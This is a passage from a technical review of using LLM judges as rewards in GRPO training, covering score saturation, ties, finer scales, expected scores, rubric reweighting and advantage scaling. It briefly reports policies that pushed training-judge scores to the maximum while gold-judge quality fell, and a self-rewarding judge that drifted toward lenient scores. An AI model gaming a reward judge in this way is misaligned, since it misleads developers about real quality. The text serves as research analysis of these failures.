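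A low W may occur because the judge is erratic, or because the eight answers are so similar in quality that even a careful judge would rank them differently from pass to pass. All eight came from one 7-billion-parameter model, so near-equal answers were probably common. The test doesn't distinguish between these causes, but a single pass gives an unreliable ranking in either case.

Suppose answer X gets a 9 in 60% of ratings and an 8 in the rest, while the slightly worse answer Y gets a 9 in 40% and an 8 in the rest. If the judge rates each once, they tie 48% of the time, X scores higher 36% of the time, and Y scores higher 16% of the time. So when their scores differ, the worse answer gets the higher score in 16 of 52 cases, or 31%. X still scores higher on average over many groups, but GRPO's normalization doesn't discount the gaps that a second rating would reverse.

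Averaging several ratings would help. In the mathematics audit, an average of eight ratings was typically less than half a point from the average of 64, close enough to make many one-point gaps meaningful. However, it requires eight times as many judge calls as a single rating.

Some of the disagreement was far larger than a point. For some answers, the 16 ratings had a standard deviation of about 4.5, which is close to the largest possible on this scale and requires a nearly even split between ratings at the two ends. The prompt probably contributed, because it required the lowest score for any answer that broke one of its listed requirements, such as factual accuracy and obedience to every instruction. The judge also had to give its score before any reasoning. If it detects a factual error on only some passes, it will give the same answer a 1 on those passes and a high score on the others.

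The average ratings varied more from prompt to prompt than among the eight answers to one prompt. GRPO subtracts each group's mean, so it can't use the differences between prompts. A histogram of all the ratings can therefore look widely spread even if ratings vary little within most groups. The histograms from the mathematics audit also pool the solutions to every problem, so they are limited evidence about ties.

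### Scores at the maximum during training

*Correct Is Not Enough* shows the starkest saturation in a training log. In TraceLift, a fixed model turns the policy's reasoning into a program, and the reward normally includes a quality score from a specially trained reward model. One experiment replaced this reward model with a prompted judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but kept the same rubric. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, which is from the same family as the judge and the same size.

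Of 600 logged samples, 573 received the maximum score. The overall average was 0.990 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the other 27 samples averaged about 0.78. The rubric covers five criteria, including the quality of the plan and the coherence of the steps, and asks for an overall score from 0 to 10 with up to one decimal place. Even with 101 possible scores, the judge gave the maximum 95.5% of the time.

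If every prompt had the same 95.5% chance of a top score, all the judge's scores would match in 69% of groups of eight. If the chance varied between prompts but still averaged 95.5%, the figure would be higher. The full rewards could still differ within those groups, because they also depended on whether the resulting programs passed their tests.

The team then tested the trained policies on four programming benchmarks. The scores below are the percentages of problems solved on the first attempt.

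| Benchmark | Before training | Test results only | Prompted judge added | Trained reward model added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 68.9 | 70.1 | 67.1 | 72.6 |
| HumanEval+ | 60.4 | 61.6 | 62.2 | 64.0 |
| MBPP | 58.0 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 61.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.5 | 32.8 | 31.8 | 36.0 |
| Average over all problems | 50.5 | 52.3 | 51.5 | 54.9 |

Adding the prompted judge did not improve on training with test results alone. The average was 0.7 points lower with the judge, but that is about nine problems out of roughly 1,230, too few to show that the judge did harm. The lack of improvement fits the paper's explanation that when most reasoning gets a near-perfect score, the judge's part of the reward reflects little more than how much the reasoning helps the fixed model.

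The 3.3-point gap between the prompted judge and the trained reward model is larger, at about 41 problems, but it can't all be attributed to saturation. The reward model was trained on sets of examples that paired sound reasoning with deliberately flawed versions of it, so its scores were probably more accurate as well as more varied. None of the team's other experiments isolates the effect of saturation by fixing the quality score at 1 and keeping the rest of the reward.

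The log also doesn't show why the scores were high. It pools its 600 samples across training steps, so a judge that gave full marks from the beginning would look the same as one whose scores rose as the policy improved. The benchmark results make a lenient judge the likelier explanation. After training, the fixed model still failed on nearly half of the test problems when it worked from the policy's reasoning, which would be surprising if that reasoning were nearly perfect on almost every sample. This comparison is inexact because the test problems differed from the training problems, and a model that is weak at programming can fail even with good instructions.

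In other logs, scores stay further below the maximum. In Patel and colleagues' training runs, the highest average rating with a GRPO-style advantage was 8.53 out of 10 after one pass through the data. Their judge was a later version of the Qwen3-30B model whose scores had saturated on mathematics, but the tasks and the prompt were different.

An average like this is a poor guide to how often groups tie. Suppose five-sixths of the rollouts get a 10 and the rest trigger the veto rule and get a 1. The average is 8.5, and if all prompts are equally difficult, 23% of groups of eight contain only 10s. A judge that gives 8s and 9s equally often has the same average, but fewer than 1% of its groups tie. Measuring the loss of signal requires logging the share of tied groups, which He and colleagues recorded for mathematics, or at least the spread of scores within each group.

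### When the judge changes during training

The judges so far were fixed models, but in self-rewarding methods each round of training changes the judge as well as the policy. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) extends the method of Yuan and colleagues, keeping its five-point prompt and starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In each of four rounds, the model wrote seven answers to every prompt and rated each answer 11 times. It also acted as a "meta-judge", choosing the more accurate of two judgments it had made of the same answer. DPO then trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers and, in the first two rounds, on pairs of better and worse judgments.

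The paper lists the five-point scale among its limitations. Answers often differed too little in quality to get different ratings, so the team had to average many judgments to separate them. As training went on, scores approached the maximum, which made further improvement hard to detect.

That second observation is ambiguous on its own, because both the answers and the judge were changing. In a separate test, after each round of judge training, the team had the current judge rate answers that the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written to a set of validation prompts. After two rounds, the average rating had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7, about two-thirds of the distance to the maximum of 5. The model that wrote the answers had not changed, so the rise came from the judge becoming more generous. The early and later ratings were therefore not comparable, though we can't tell from this test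 which judge was more accurate, because the early one may have been too harsh.

One explanation is the meta-judge's preference for higher scores. When two judgments of an answer gave different scores, the meta-judge chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Training on these choices taught the judge to treat the higher score as nearly always the more accurate one.

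The drift seems to have made the judge somewhat less able to tell answers apart. The team tested each version of the judge on pairs of answers that GPT-4 had ranked, and calculated its agreement with GPT-4 once with ties counted as half an agreement and once with ties left out. Together, the two figures imply that the original model tied on about 8% of pairs. The share was 10% after the first round of training and 23% after the second, and it stayed near that level. These ties occurred even though each score was an average of 11 ratings.

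In a comparison run without judge training, the implied share started higher, at around 20% in the first two rounds, but fell to about 5% in the last two. The test used only about 170 pairs, so these percentages are rough.

The judge also began to give scores such as 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, although its instructions called for whole points. According to the paper, these fractions allow finer distinctions near the top of the scale. They evidently did not offset the crowding, since the share of ties rose over the same period. On pairs that the judge scored differently, its agreement with GPT-4 may have improved slightly, from 57% after the first round to 60% after the fourth.

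The answers also seemed to improve. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the length-corrected win rate rose in every round, from 22.9% for the original model to 39.4% at the end. The comparison run without judge training reached 35.5%. Better answers and a more lenient judge therefore both raised the training scores, and the scores alone could not show how much each contributed. The continued gains also show that a judge whose ratings cluster together can still be useful to a method that averages 11 ratings and trains only on the best and worst of seven answers, two protections that a recipe with one rating per rollout lacks.

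A fixed judge can't drift in this way, so if its average rating rises on the same prompts, the answers must have changed. But they may not have improved. In Liu and colleagues' work, some policies earned top scores from the training judges while their scores from the gold judge fell.

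## Experiments with finer scores

Rescaling cannot separate two answers with the same rating, so breaking a tie requires more information from the judge. Researchers have tried to get it by lengthening the scale, reading the probabilities the judge assigns to each possible rating, rating each answer several times, or rating separate criteria. The table shows each method applied to two invented answers, X and Y, that both get a 9 on a scale from 1 to 10.

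| Method | X | Y | Judge calls for a group of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rating from 1 to 10 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| One rating from 1 to 100 | 93 | 88 | 8 |
| Expected score | 9.2 | 8.8 | 8 |
| Average of four ratings | 9.25 | 8.75 | 32 |
| Five separate criteria | 0.9 | 0.8 | 40, or 8 with all criteria in one call |

Every method puts X ahead here because the example assumes the judge can detect that X is better. The main objection to finer scores is that the extra digits may be noise, and GRPO's normalization would turn that noise into full-strength updates.

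### More points on the scale

The change that adds the least compute, almost none per judgment, is to ask for a rating from 1 to 100 and divide it by 100. Ties become rarer only if the judge uses the new scores. A judge that gives only 85, 90 and 95 produces ties as often as one that gives only 8, 9 and 10 with the same frequencies. In the TraceLift experiment, the prompted judge gave nearly every sample the maximum despite having 101 possible scores.

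*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared scales of 9 and 99 points on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a preferred and a rejected answer. When each score was the judge's most probable rating, the longer scale cut tied pairs from 35% to 24% for Llama-3.1-8B but raised them from 17% to 20% for GPT-4o. Accuracy, with a tie counted as half correct, fell from 84.0% to 81.7% for GPT-4o and barely changed for Llama. The judges may favour a few familiar numbers on a long scale. When each score was instead the probability-weighted average of the possible ratings, rounded to the nearest point, the longer scale cut ties from 16% to 3% for GPT-4o and from 26% to 7% for Llama. The judges' probabilities therefore contained distinctions that were missing from their most probable ratings.

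*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* tested scale length in actual training. Each medical or scientific question has its own rubric, and the judge assesses one criterion at a time. It returns either true or false, or an integer from 0 for no match to 10 for full satisfaction. The reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

where w_k is the weight of criterion k, which is negative for undesirable features. The verdict z_k is 1 for true and 0 for false, or the integer score divided by ten.

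The team trained two small policies with GRPO in groups of eight, using two judges, and scored the results with a gold judge, GPT-OSS-120B. They trained on medical and science questions and used two test sets for each field, which gave 16 comparisons. The table shows test scores out of 100, first with true/false verdicts and then with the 0 to 10 scale.

| Policy | Training judge | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
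|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 14.0 → 13.9 | 26.6 → 25.5 | 37.1 → 40.0 | 30.2 → 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GPT-OSS-20B | 15.8 → 16.4 | 28.0 → 28.5 | 38.3 → 40.2 | 33.4 → 34.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B | 26.0 → 25.2 | 31.3 → 31.5 | 55.8 → 55.5 | 51.6 → 50.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-OSS-20B | 26.1 → 26.9 | 32.1 → 32.6 | 55.7 → 58.9 | 52.2 → 52.0 |

The finer scale won 10 of the 16 comparisons. Sixteen coin tosses would produce at least ten heads 23% of the time, so the overall count is weak evidence. The pattern by judge is clearer. With GPT-OSS-20B, the finer scale won seven of eight, by an average of 1.1 points. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, it won only three of eight. In a further test with Qwen2.5-7B as both policy and judge, it won three of four.

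The paper measures lost signal in two ways. The tie rate is the share of equal pairs within a group, averaged over all groups:

$$\text{tie rate} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{g=1}^{N} \frac{\text{pairs in group } g \text{ with equal rewards}}{\text{all pairs in group } g}$$

The uniformity rate is the share of groups in which every reward is the same. If six rollouts get 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0, the group is not uniform, but 15 of its 28 pairs of rewards are equal, which gives a tie rate of 54%.

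The 0 to 10 scale lowered the tie rate in all eight combinations of policy, judge and field, and the uniformity rate in seven. With true/false verdicts, between 26% and 38% of pairs tied, but only 3% to 8% of groups were uniform. Because few groups had lost their whole signal, any benefit from finer scores came mostly from separating tied pairs in groups that already had some variation.

The finer verdicts were not consistently more accurate when compared with verdicts from three stronger models. GPT-OSS-20B was less accurate on the 0 to 10 scale than with true/false verdicts in all four of its settings, even though that judge gained the most from the scale in training. Qwen2.5-3B was more accurate on the scale in three of four settings. However, accuracy is measured differently for the two formats. A true/false verdict is either right or wrong, while a rating one point from the stronger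 models' average counts as 90% correct.

A similar difference affects the finding that ratings were more repeatable in seven of eight settings. If a judge answers "true" 60% of the time to a half-satisfied criterion, two verdicts agree 52% of the time. A judge that gives 5 and 6 equally often averages 95% on the paper's measure, because a one-point difference lowers the score by only a tenth.

The published prompts also differ in order. The true/false prompt asks for an explanation before the verdict, whereas the 0 to 10 prompt lists the score first. The same paper reports that putting true/false verdicts first usually improved training, especially with the small judge. Against verdict-first true/false prompts, the 0 to 10 scale wins only 7 of 16 comparisons. All seven wins are with GPT-OSS-20B, the more capable judge, so the case for finer verdicts holds only for that judge.

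An ablation in *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) seems to favour coarse scales, although the ratings came from the policy, not from a judge. The policy, Qwen3-8B, learns to be a verifier. It reads a problem with one correct and one incorrect solution, and rates each solution. Replacing a 0 to 10 scale with a four-point scale (−2, −1, 1 and 2) raised accuracy, averaged over 16 attempts, from 37% to 56% on coding problems like those used in training, and from 50% to 53% on mathematics.

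The reward depends on the correct solution's rating minus the incorrect solution's rating. A difference of 3 or 4 earns 1 point, and a difference of 1 or 2 earns half a point. A difference from 0 to −2 loses 1 point, and anything lower loses 2. Test cases determine beforehand which program is correct, so no LLM judge affects the reward.

The ablation therefore shows that a verifier can learn more easily when it answers on a short scale, but it is little evidence of how finely a judge should score a policy. It also changed more than the number of points, because gaps on a 0 to 10 scale can reach 10 and the published reward rule covers gaps only up to 4. Garg and colleagues suggest that the longer scale weakened the signal by producing many small partial credits. The share of coding problems that the verifier got right at least once in 16 attempts fell slightly, from 85% to 83%, so the short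 scale mainly made the verifier more consistent.

### The expected score

Lee's and Liu's groups both used the expected score as a reward. It weights each valid rating by the probability the judge gives it:

$$E[s] = \frac{\sum_s s\,P(s)}{\sum_s P(s)}$$

Suppose the judge's probabilities for X are 0.3 for a 10, 0.6 for a 9 and 0.1 for an 8. For Y they are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The most likely rating is 9 in both cases, but the expected scores are 9.2 and 8.8. Computing the expected score takes no extra judge calls, but it requires access to the judge's token probabilities. It is simplest when every rating is a single token, which is easier to ensure with a scale that ends at 9.

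Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the expected score with the most likely rating across four judges, two benchmarks and several prompt formats, including comparisons between answers. The expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for pointwise ratings from 1 to 9.

| Judge | Most likely rating, explanation first | Expected score, explanation first | Most likely rating, no explanation | Expected score, no explanation |
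|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3% | 64.6% | 66.0% | 75.2% |

All four judges did best with the expected score and no explanation. Writing an explanation first tends to commit the judge to one verdict, which concentrates the probability on a single rating. The expected score then differs little from the most likely rating. For GPT-4o, the standard deviation of the possible ratings averaged about 0.8 points without an explanation and 0.3 points after one. Dropping the explanation raised accuracy by 6.5 points on average when the expected score was used, but by only 1.4 points when the most likely rating was used.

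These were brief explanations from general-purpose models, so the result may not apply to judges trained to reason at length. Removing the reasoning may also harm training. In Liu and colleagues' work, the judges whose scores most policies drove to the maximum while quality fell were those that scored without reasoning.

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) combined the expected score with a 100-point scale and checked whether a judge's scores agreed with its own direct comparisons. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the share of conflicting pairs fell from 23.3% on a five-point scale to 14.9% with both changes. An ablation that appears to add each change separately gives 17.1% for the expected score and 17.9% for the longer scale.

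The drop may overstate the improvement. The measure counts equal scores as a conflict whenever the comparison produces a winner, so even random tie-breaking would lower it. If 17% of all pairs conflicted for this reason, breaking those ties at random would remove about 8.5 percentage points of conflict without adding any information about quality. The new scores had a small advantage on a more direct test. They were closer than the old ones to the reference score in 51.8% of cases on the five-point scale and 54.5% on the 100-point scale.

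The team also used the scores to select training pairs for DPO. Llama-3.1-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 20.9% with five-point scores to 24.2% with the finer ones, and Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 15.1% to 18.8%. Correcting for answer length shrank the gains to 1.4 and 1.7 points, about the size of the sampling error with 805 test questions, so part of the benefit seems to come from longer answers. Because DPO ignores the size of the gap between scores, this experiment doesn't test how GRPO would respond to small differences in score.

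A judge can also learn to give more meaningful expected scores. Ji, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter judge to rate steps in proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Experts supplied fractional labels from 1 to 5. Labels of 3.6 and 4.4 both round to 4, so ordinary training on integers would discard the difference. The team added a term to the training loss that penalizes the squared distance between the expected score and the original label:

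$$L = L_{\text{text}} + 0.5 \cdot \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(E[s_k] - y_k\right)^2$$

Here L_text is the usual loss for predicting the written judgment, y_k is the expert's label, and k runs over three aspects of the step: its logic, its fit with the current state of the proof, and its clarity.

When one of two steps was correct and the other flawed, the new judge ranked the pair correctly 84.6% of the time. The figure was 78.5% for a judge trained without the extra loss term, whose integer ratings the team used directly. The judges differed in both their training and how their scores were read, so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed. The new judge also writes a critique before scoring, so the extra loss term may counteract the narrowing that explanations cause. Ji and colleagues tested the judge only on its own, not as a source of rewards.

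### The average of repeated ratings

Averaging m ratings of the same answer gives steps of 1/m instead of 1. If X gets 9, 9, 10 and 9 and Y gets 9, 8, 9 and 9, the first ratings tie but the averages are 9.25 and 8.75. If single ratings of an answer have a standard deviation of σ, the random error of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Small differences take many ratings to detect because the standard error falls only with the square root of the number of ratings. If σ is 0.8 points and the true averages of two answers differ by half a point, the judge must rate each answer about 21 times for that gap to be twice the standard error of the difference. A group of eight answers would then need 168 ratings. A gap of 0.2 points requires 128 ratings per answer.

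DeepSeek used this approach in DeepSeek-GRM, a judge model described in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025). For each prompt, the judge writes its own evaluation principles, critiques the candidate answers and gives each an integer score. DeepSeek repeats this k times and adds up each answer's scores, a step called voting in the paper. Eight scores from 1 to 10 give a total between 8 and 80, which has 73 possible values instead of 10. In a refined version, a second model filters out poor critiques before the vote. DeepSeek-GRM can take several candidate answers as input at once, so its scores are not strictly pointwise ratings.

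Without an explanation, a judge draws every rating of an answer from the same set of probabilities. The average of many ratings then approaches the expected score, which a single call provides, and repeated calls are wasteful. With an explanation, each call produces a different critique c, and the variance of the ratings has two parts:

$$\text{Var}(s) = E[\text{Var}(s \mid c)] + \text{Var}(E[s \mid c])$$

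The expected score removes only the first part, the uncertainty that remains once the critique is complete. Wang, Zhang and Choi's measurements suggest that this part is small. Averaging over several critiques also reduces the second part, the variation from one critique to the next. In preliminary tests, Ji and colleagues found that random sampling sometimes changed both the critique and the score. They generated a single critique without randomness, which makes the score reproducible but doesn't make the critique more representative.

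Averaging cannot correct an error that the judge makes every time, such as a preference for long answers. It also does not guarantee distinct scores, since the self-rewarding judge in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* still produced many ties.

### Rubrics, and criteria that saturate

With a rubric, the judge answers several questions instead of giving one rating. Suppose a rubric has five true/false criteria with weights of 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1. A response that fails only the criterion with weight 1 gets a reward of 0.9, and one that fails only a criterion with weight 2 gets 0.8. Two responses that each fail one criterion with weight 2 tie at 0.8, even if they fail different criteria. A rubric is not necessarily a finer scale than a single rating, since five equally weighted criteria allow only six possible rewards, while a rating from 1 to 10 allows ten.

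Judging each criterion separately is also slow. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B with six rollouts per prompt and rubrics of up to 25 criteria, so a single prompt could require 150 judge calls. Each run took about 26 hours, most of it spent on judging, even though the judge ran on a fast hosted service.

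A judge can assess the whole rubric in one call, but this may bring back the ties. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* reports the worst case for Qwen3-1.7B trained on science questions with the small judge, where the single call raised the tie rate from 26% to 64% and the uniformity rate from 3% to 34%. The small judge marked more criteria as satisfied when it assessed them together, especially those near the start and middle of the list. GPT-OSS-20B was much less affected. Even in the worst case, test scores fell by only 1.1 and 2.2 points.

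Ahmadi and colleagues designed their reward to vary within groups. Let s be the share of available positive points that an answer earns, ρ the share of available penalty points that it incurs, and n the number of criteria. Their most successful version was

$$r = 20\,\left[\max(0,\; s - 0.5\rho)\right]^{1.2} \left(1 + 0.2\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 26}\right)$$

It raised accuracy on 500 heart-related questions from 36.2% to 50.2%. Training with a single overall rating reached 41.2%, and training with a simpler weighted sum of true/false criteria reached 39.6%, so splitting the judgment into criteria was not enough to beat a single rating.

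Ahmadi and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the formula's last factor, which gives larger rewards on prompts with longer rubrics. But all six rollouts for a prompt share the same n, so GRPO's normalization cancels this factor. The gain must come from something else, possibly the point values of the criteria or the treatment of penalties. GPT-OSS-120B was also the judge in both training and evaluation, so some of the improvement may reflect that judge's preferences. A clinician rated 34 of the trained model's 56 answers clinically acceptable, but did not review the untrained model's answers for comparison.

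Individual criteria can reach their ceilings too. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Focal Reward* how easy criteria such as fluency and correct formatting saturate early in training, while harder ones such as weighing subtle trade-offs stay far from the maximum. A criterion on which all rollouts in a group score the same does no direct harm, because GRPO cancels the shared score when it subtracts the group mean. But when a criterion with a large weight is nearly saturated, a trivial difference in polish can outweigh a missed requirement.

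Their method reduces the weight of saturated criteria during training. The judge scores every rollout from 0 to 10 on each criterion, using the other rollouts in the group as references. The method then estimates how saturated criterion k is:

$$P_k = \frac{1}{10} \sum_i g_i\,\bar{s}_{ik}$$

Here s̄_ik is rollout i's average score on the criterion. The weights g_i add up to 1 and are larger for rollouts with higher overall rewards, so P_k mostly reflects the best answers in the group. The method multiplies each criterion's original weight by (1 − P_k + ε)², where ε is a small constant, and rescales the results to keep the total weight unchanged.

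Suppose fluency and obedience to the instructions start with equal weights, and their saturation estimates are 0.9 and 0.4. Ignoring ε, the multipliers are 0.01 and 0.36, so the new weights are about 0.03 and 0.97. Under equal weights, an answer with 10 for fluency and 5 for obedience gets 7.5 and beats an answer with 8 and 6, which gets 7.0. After reweighting, the first answer gets 5.1 and loses to the second, which gets 6.1. Reweighting reuses the existing scores, so it needs no extra judge calls.

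Huang and colleagues tested the method on three models and six benchmarks. When they started from weights suggested by GPT-4o, it beat the best fixed weighting in all 18 comparisons, and its average score was 1.3 to 2.5 points higher, depending on the model. This is good evidence that fixed weights leave some of the information in a rubric unused. But reweighting still can't separate two rollouts with identical scores on every criterion, and it helps little once all the criteria are saturated.

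At that point training needs new criteria. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) replaces criteria while training an agent that writes research reports. A language model proposes new criteria based on differences among the current rollouts, and the procedure discards criteria on which every rollout gets the same score. The rubric can then still distinguish between rollouts as the policy improves, but rewards from different stages of training are no longer directly comparable.

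### Whether the extra digits are noise

A finer score helps only if it breaks ties correctly more often than chance. Suppose it puts the better of two tied answers ahead with probability q. Over many pairs, the correct updates outweigh the wrong ones by

$$q - (1 - q) = 2q - 1$$

At q = 0.5 the net effect is zero, and at q = 0.7 it is 40% of what perfect tie-breaking would achieve.

Wang, Zhang and Choi measured q for the expected score on RewardBench pairs where the model's most likely ratings were equal. The expected score favoured the preferred answer in 72% of these pairs for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama-3.1-8B. Since GPT-4o tied on 17% of pairs, better tie-breaking adds about 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50) = 3.7 points of accuracy, nearly all of the expected score's 4-point advantage over the most likely rating. The same calculation for Llama gives 6.7 points of a 7.1-point advantage.

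The extra digits therefore contained information about quality. The advantage is probably smaller in training, because rollouts from one policy are often closer in quality than a preferred and a rejected answer.

A policy can improve even when its judge produces more ties. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, asking the small judge for its true/false verdict before the explanation increased both the tie rate and the uniformity rate in all four settings. For Qwen3-1.7B on science questions, the tie rate rose from 26% to 34%. Yet the policies trained this way scored higher in all eight comparisons. The paper suggests that a weak judge may write an inaccurate explanation and then base its verdict on it. If so, better verdicts made up for the loss of resolution.

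Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to rewrite questions so that a search system finds documents containing the answer. One reward was a hit or miss. Another graded how many useful documents appeared and how high they ranked, with deductions for unfaithful or badly formed rewrites. A third added a rubric based on experts' assessments of about 100 rewrites, with four criteria that an LLM judge scores 0, 1 or 2. Before training, the team measured how often each reward varied within groups of eight.

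| Reward | Groups with varied rewards | Recall in the top three results |
|---|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | – | 71.9% |
| Hit or miss | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Graded search results | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Graded search results and rubric | 43.9–44.6% | 73.6–74.0% |

The graded reward varied in more than six times as many groups as the hit-or-miss reward, but the resulting policy did only as well as the original questions. Adding the rubric increased the share of groups with varying rewards by only about three percentage points, but raised recall by about two points. Recall depends on whether the retrieved text contains a known answer, so the judge's preferences cannot explain this gain. The gain evidently came more from what the rubric measured than from the number of ties it broke.

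## Experiments with rescaling and reweighting the same scores

Several methods keep the same judge and change only how the training algorithm uses the scores. They can change how strongly training responds to a group whose ratings nearly match, or make some other use of a group whose ratings are all equal, but they can't separate two answers that both got a 10. The table applies the main methods to three groups of eight answers.

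| Method | What it changes | Advantage of a 9 among seven 10s | Advantage of a 1 among seven 10s | Eight 10s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | – | −2.65 | −2.65 | 0 |
| Subtract the mean only | Near-ties | −0.88 | −7.88 | 0 |
| Divide by a batch-wide standard deviation of 1.5 | Near-ties | −0.58 | −5.25 | 0 |
| Split the scale into thresholds | Near-ties | −2.65 | −23.8 | 0 |
| Use ranks, with ties sharing the average rank | Near-ties | −2 | −2 | 0 |
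| Discard tied groups and resample | Tied groups | −2.65 | −2.65 | Replaced |
| Add one virtual reward to tied groups | Tied groups | −2.65 | −2.65 | +0.35 each |

### Removing the group's standard deviation

The simplest change is to subtract the group mean without dividing by the group's standard deviation. Li and colleagues, who trained the recommender of films, books and music, cite *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) for the point that this division biases the update. *Plan-R1* (2025), which applies GRPO to trajectory planning, reports that its rewards vary more within unsafe groups than within safe ones, so standard GRPO gives less weight to the trajectories that matter most for safety.

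Skipping the division also weakens the rewards relative to the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Rewards between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so GRPO's division at least doubles every distance from the mean, and developers tune the penalty to suit these larger distances. *Plan-R1* restores the balance with a fixed constant and reports stable performance across a wide range of constants. The mismatch grows as ratings saturate. If a judge gives 9s and 10s equally often and the recipe divides them by ten, the standard deviation is 0.05 and GRPO multiplies the distances by 20. A constant that suits the varied ratings at the start of a run may therefore be too small near the end, when the ratings have saturated, and let the penalty dominate.

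A batch-wide scale adjusts automatically because it subtracts each group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of all the rewards in the batch. A nine-point gap therefore still counts nine times as much as a one-point gap. This keeps near-ties from being amplified only if the batch also contains larger differences. Suppose every answer has a 99% chance of a 10 and otherwise gets a 9. The batch-wide standard deviation is then about 0.1, and a lone 9 in a group of eight gets an advantage of about −8.8, more than three times as large as under standard GRPO. The whole update comes from the few groups that are not tied. Differences between prompts reduce the effect because they raise the batch-wide standard deviation.

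Li and colleagues tested per-group and batch-wide scaling with their averaged reward, the share of responders who had named a title. In the Llama-3.2-3B run that broke down under per-group scaling, the policy's divergence from its reference model jumped from 0.6 to 47, and its answers grew from 150 tokens to more than 400. With batch-wide scaling, recall (the share of the responders' titles that appear in the policy's list of 20) rose from 23.9% at step 750 to 25.4% at step 1,500. But the policy's divergence still spiked as high as 10.6, and its lists eventually grew past 20 titles.

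Qwen3.5-2B trained normally on the same reward with per-group scaling, but both the model and the length control differed from the failed run, so it is unclear which difference prevented the breakdown. In one of the three Qwen3.5-2B runs, divergence briefly spiked to 392 before recovering.

Another experiment is more useful for anyone who plans to average a judge's ratings. They averaged the reward over one, two, four or all of a request's responders. Averaging over more responders makes the reward finer and less noisy. Recall on validation requests was as follows:

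| Responders averaged | One fixed scale for all groups | Per-group standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.5% | 24.0% |
| 2 | 24.0% | 24.3% |
| 4 | 24.7% | 24.7% |
| All | 24.9% | 23.7% |

Each step towards a finer reward helped when the scale was fixed, but the last step undid the gains when rewards were scaled per group. Li and colleagues suggest that averaging produced small gaps between rewards, which the per-group scaling then inflated. Expected scores and averages of repeated ratings also produce small gaps, so their benefit may depend on how the algorithm scales rewards.

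The loss from per-group scaling depended on how the team sampled requests. It appeared when they sampled requests in proportion to their number of responders, which favours the requests with the most fine-grained rewards. When they sampled requests uniformly, per-group scaling beat the batch-wide scale by 0.6 points with the averaged reward on the 2B model. With their preferred right-or-wrong reward, it was 0.7 points ahead at 2B and level at 4B and 9B.

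### Splitting the scale into thresholds

ODRPO, the method that Patel and colleagues developed after measuring how often their judge changed its ratings, turns one rating from 1 to 10 into ten pass-or-fail tests. Test k asks whether the rating is at least k. A rating of 7 passes the first seven tests and fails the last three. The algorithm computes an ordinary GRPO advantage for each test and adds up the results:

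$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k\,\frac{r_i^{(k)} - \mu^{(k)}}{\sigma^{(k)}}$$

Here r_i^(k) is 1 if rollout i passes test k and 0 if it fails, μ^(k) and σ^(k) are the mean and standard deviation of these results within the group, and w_k is an optional weight.

In a group of seven 10s and one 9, all eight rollouts pass the first nine tests, so those tests contribute nothing. Seven pass the tenth and one fails, which gives a mean of 0.875 and a standard deviation of 0.33. The 9 gets −2.65 and each 10 gets +0.38, exactly as in GRPO. If the low rating is a 1 instead, that rollout fails nine tests and gets −2.65 on each, for a total of −23.8, while each 10 gets a total of +3.4. In a tied group, all the rollouts have the same result on each test, so each rollout's total is still zero.

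Without weights, this method is close to subtracting the group mean from the rating. The ten test results add up to the rating, so without dividing by the standard deviation, the tests' advantages would add up to exactly the rating minus the group mean. When a test splits a group of eight, the division multiplies that test's contribution by between 2 (four pass and four fail) and 3.02 (one differs from the rest). The thresholds therefore restore the size of the gaps that GRPO discards, with only a moderate adjustment.

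The weights change more. Patel and colleagues' first scheme, Gini weighting, uses

$$w_k = \sqrt{k}\,\left(0.1 + 4\mu^{(k)}(1 - \mu^{(k)})\right)$$

The second factor is largest when half the group passes, so tests at the edge of the policy's ability count most. The square root favours the higher tests. A second scheme, Gini-Median, also shrinks the weight of tests below the group's median rating. For a group whose other seven ratings are 10s, the low answer's advantage becomes:

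| Scheme | Advantage of a 9 | Advantage of a 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −2.65 | −2.65 | 1 |
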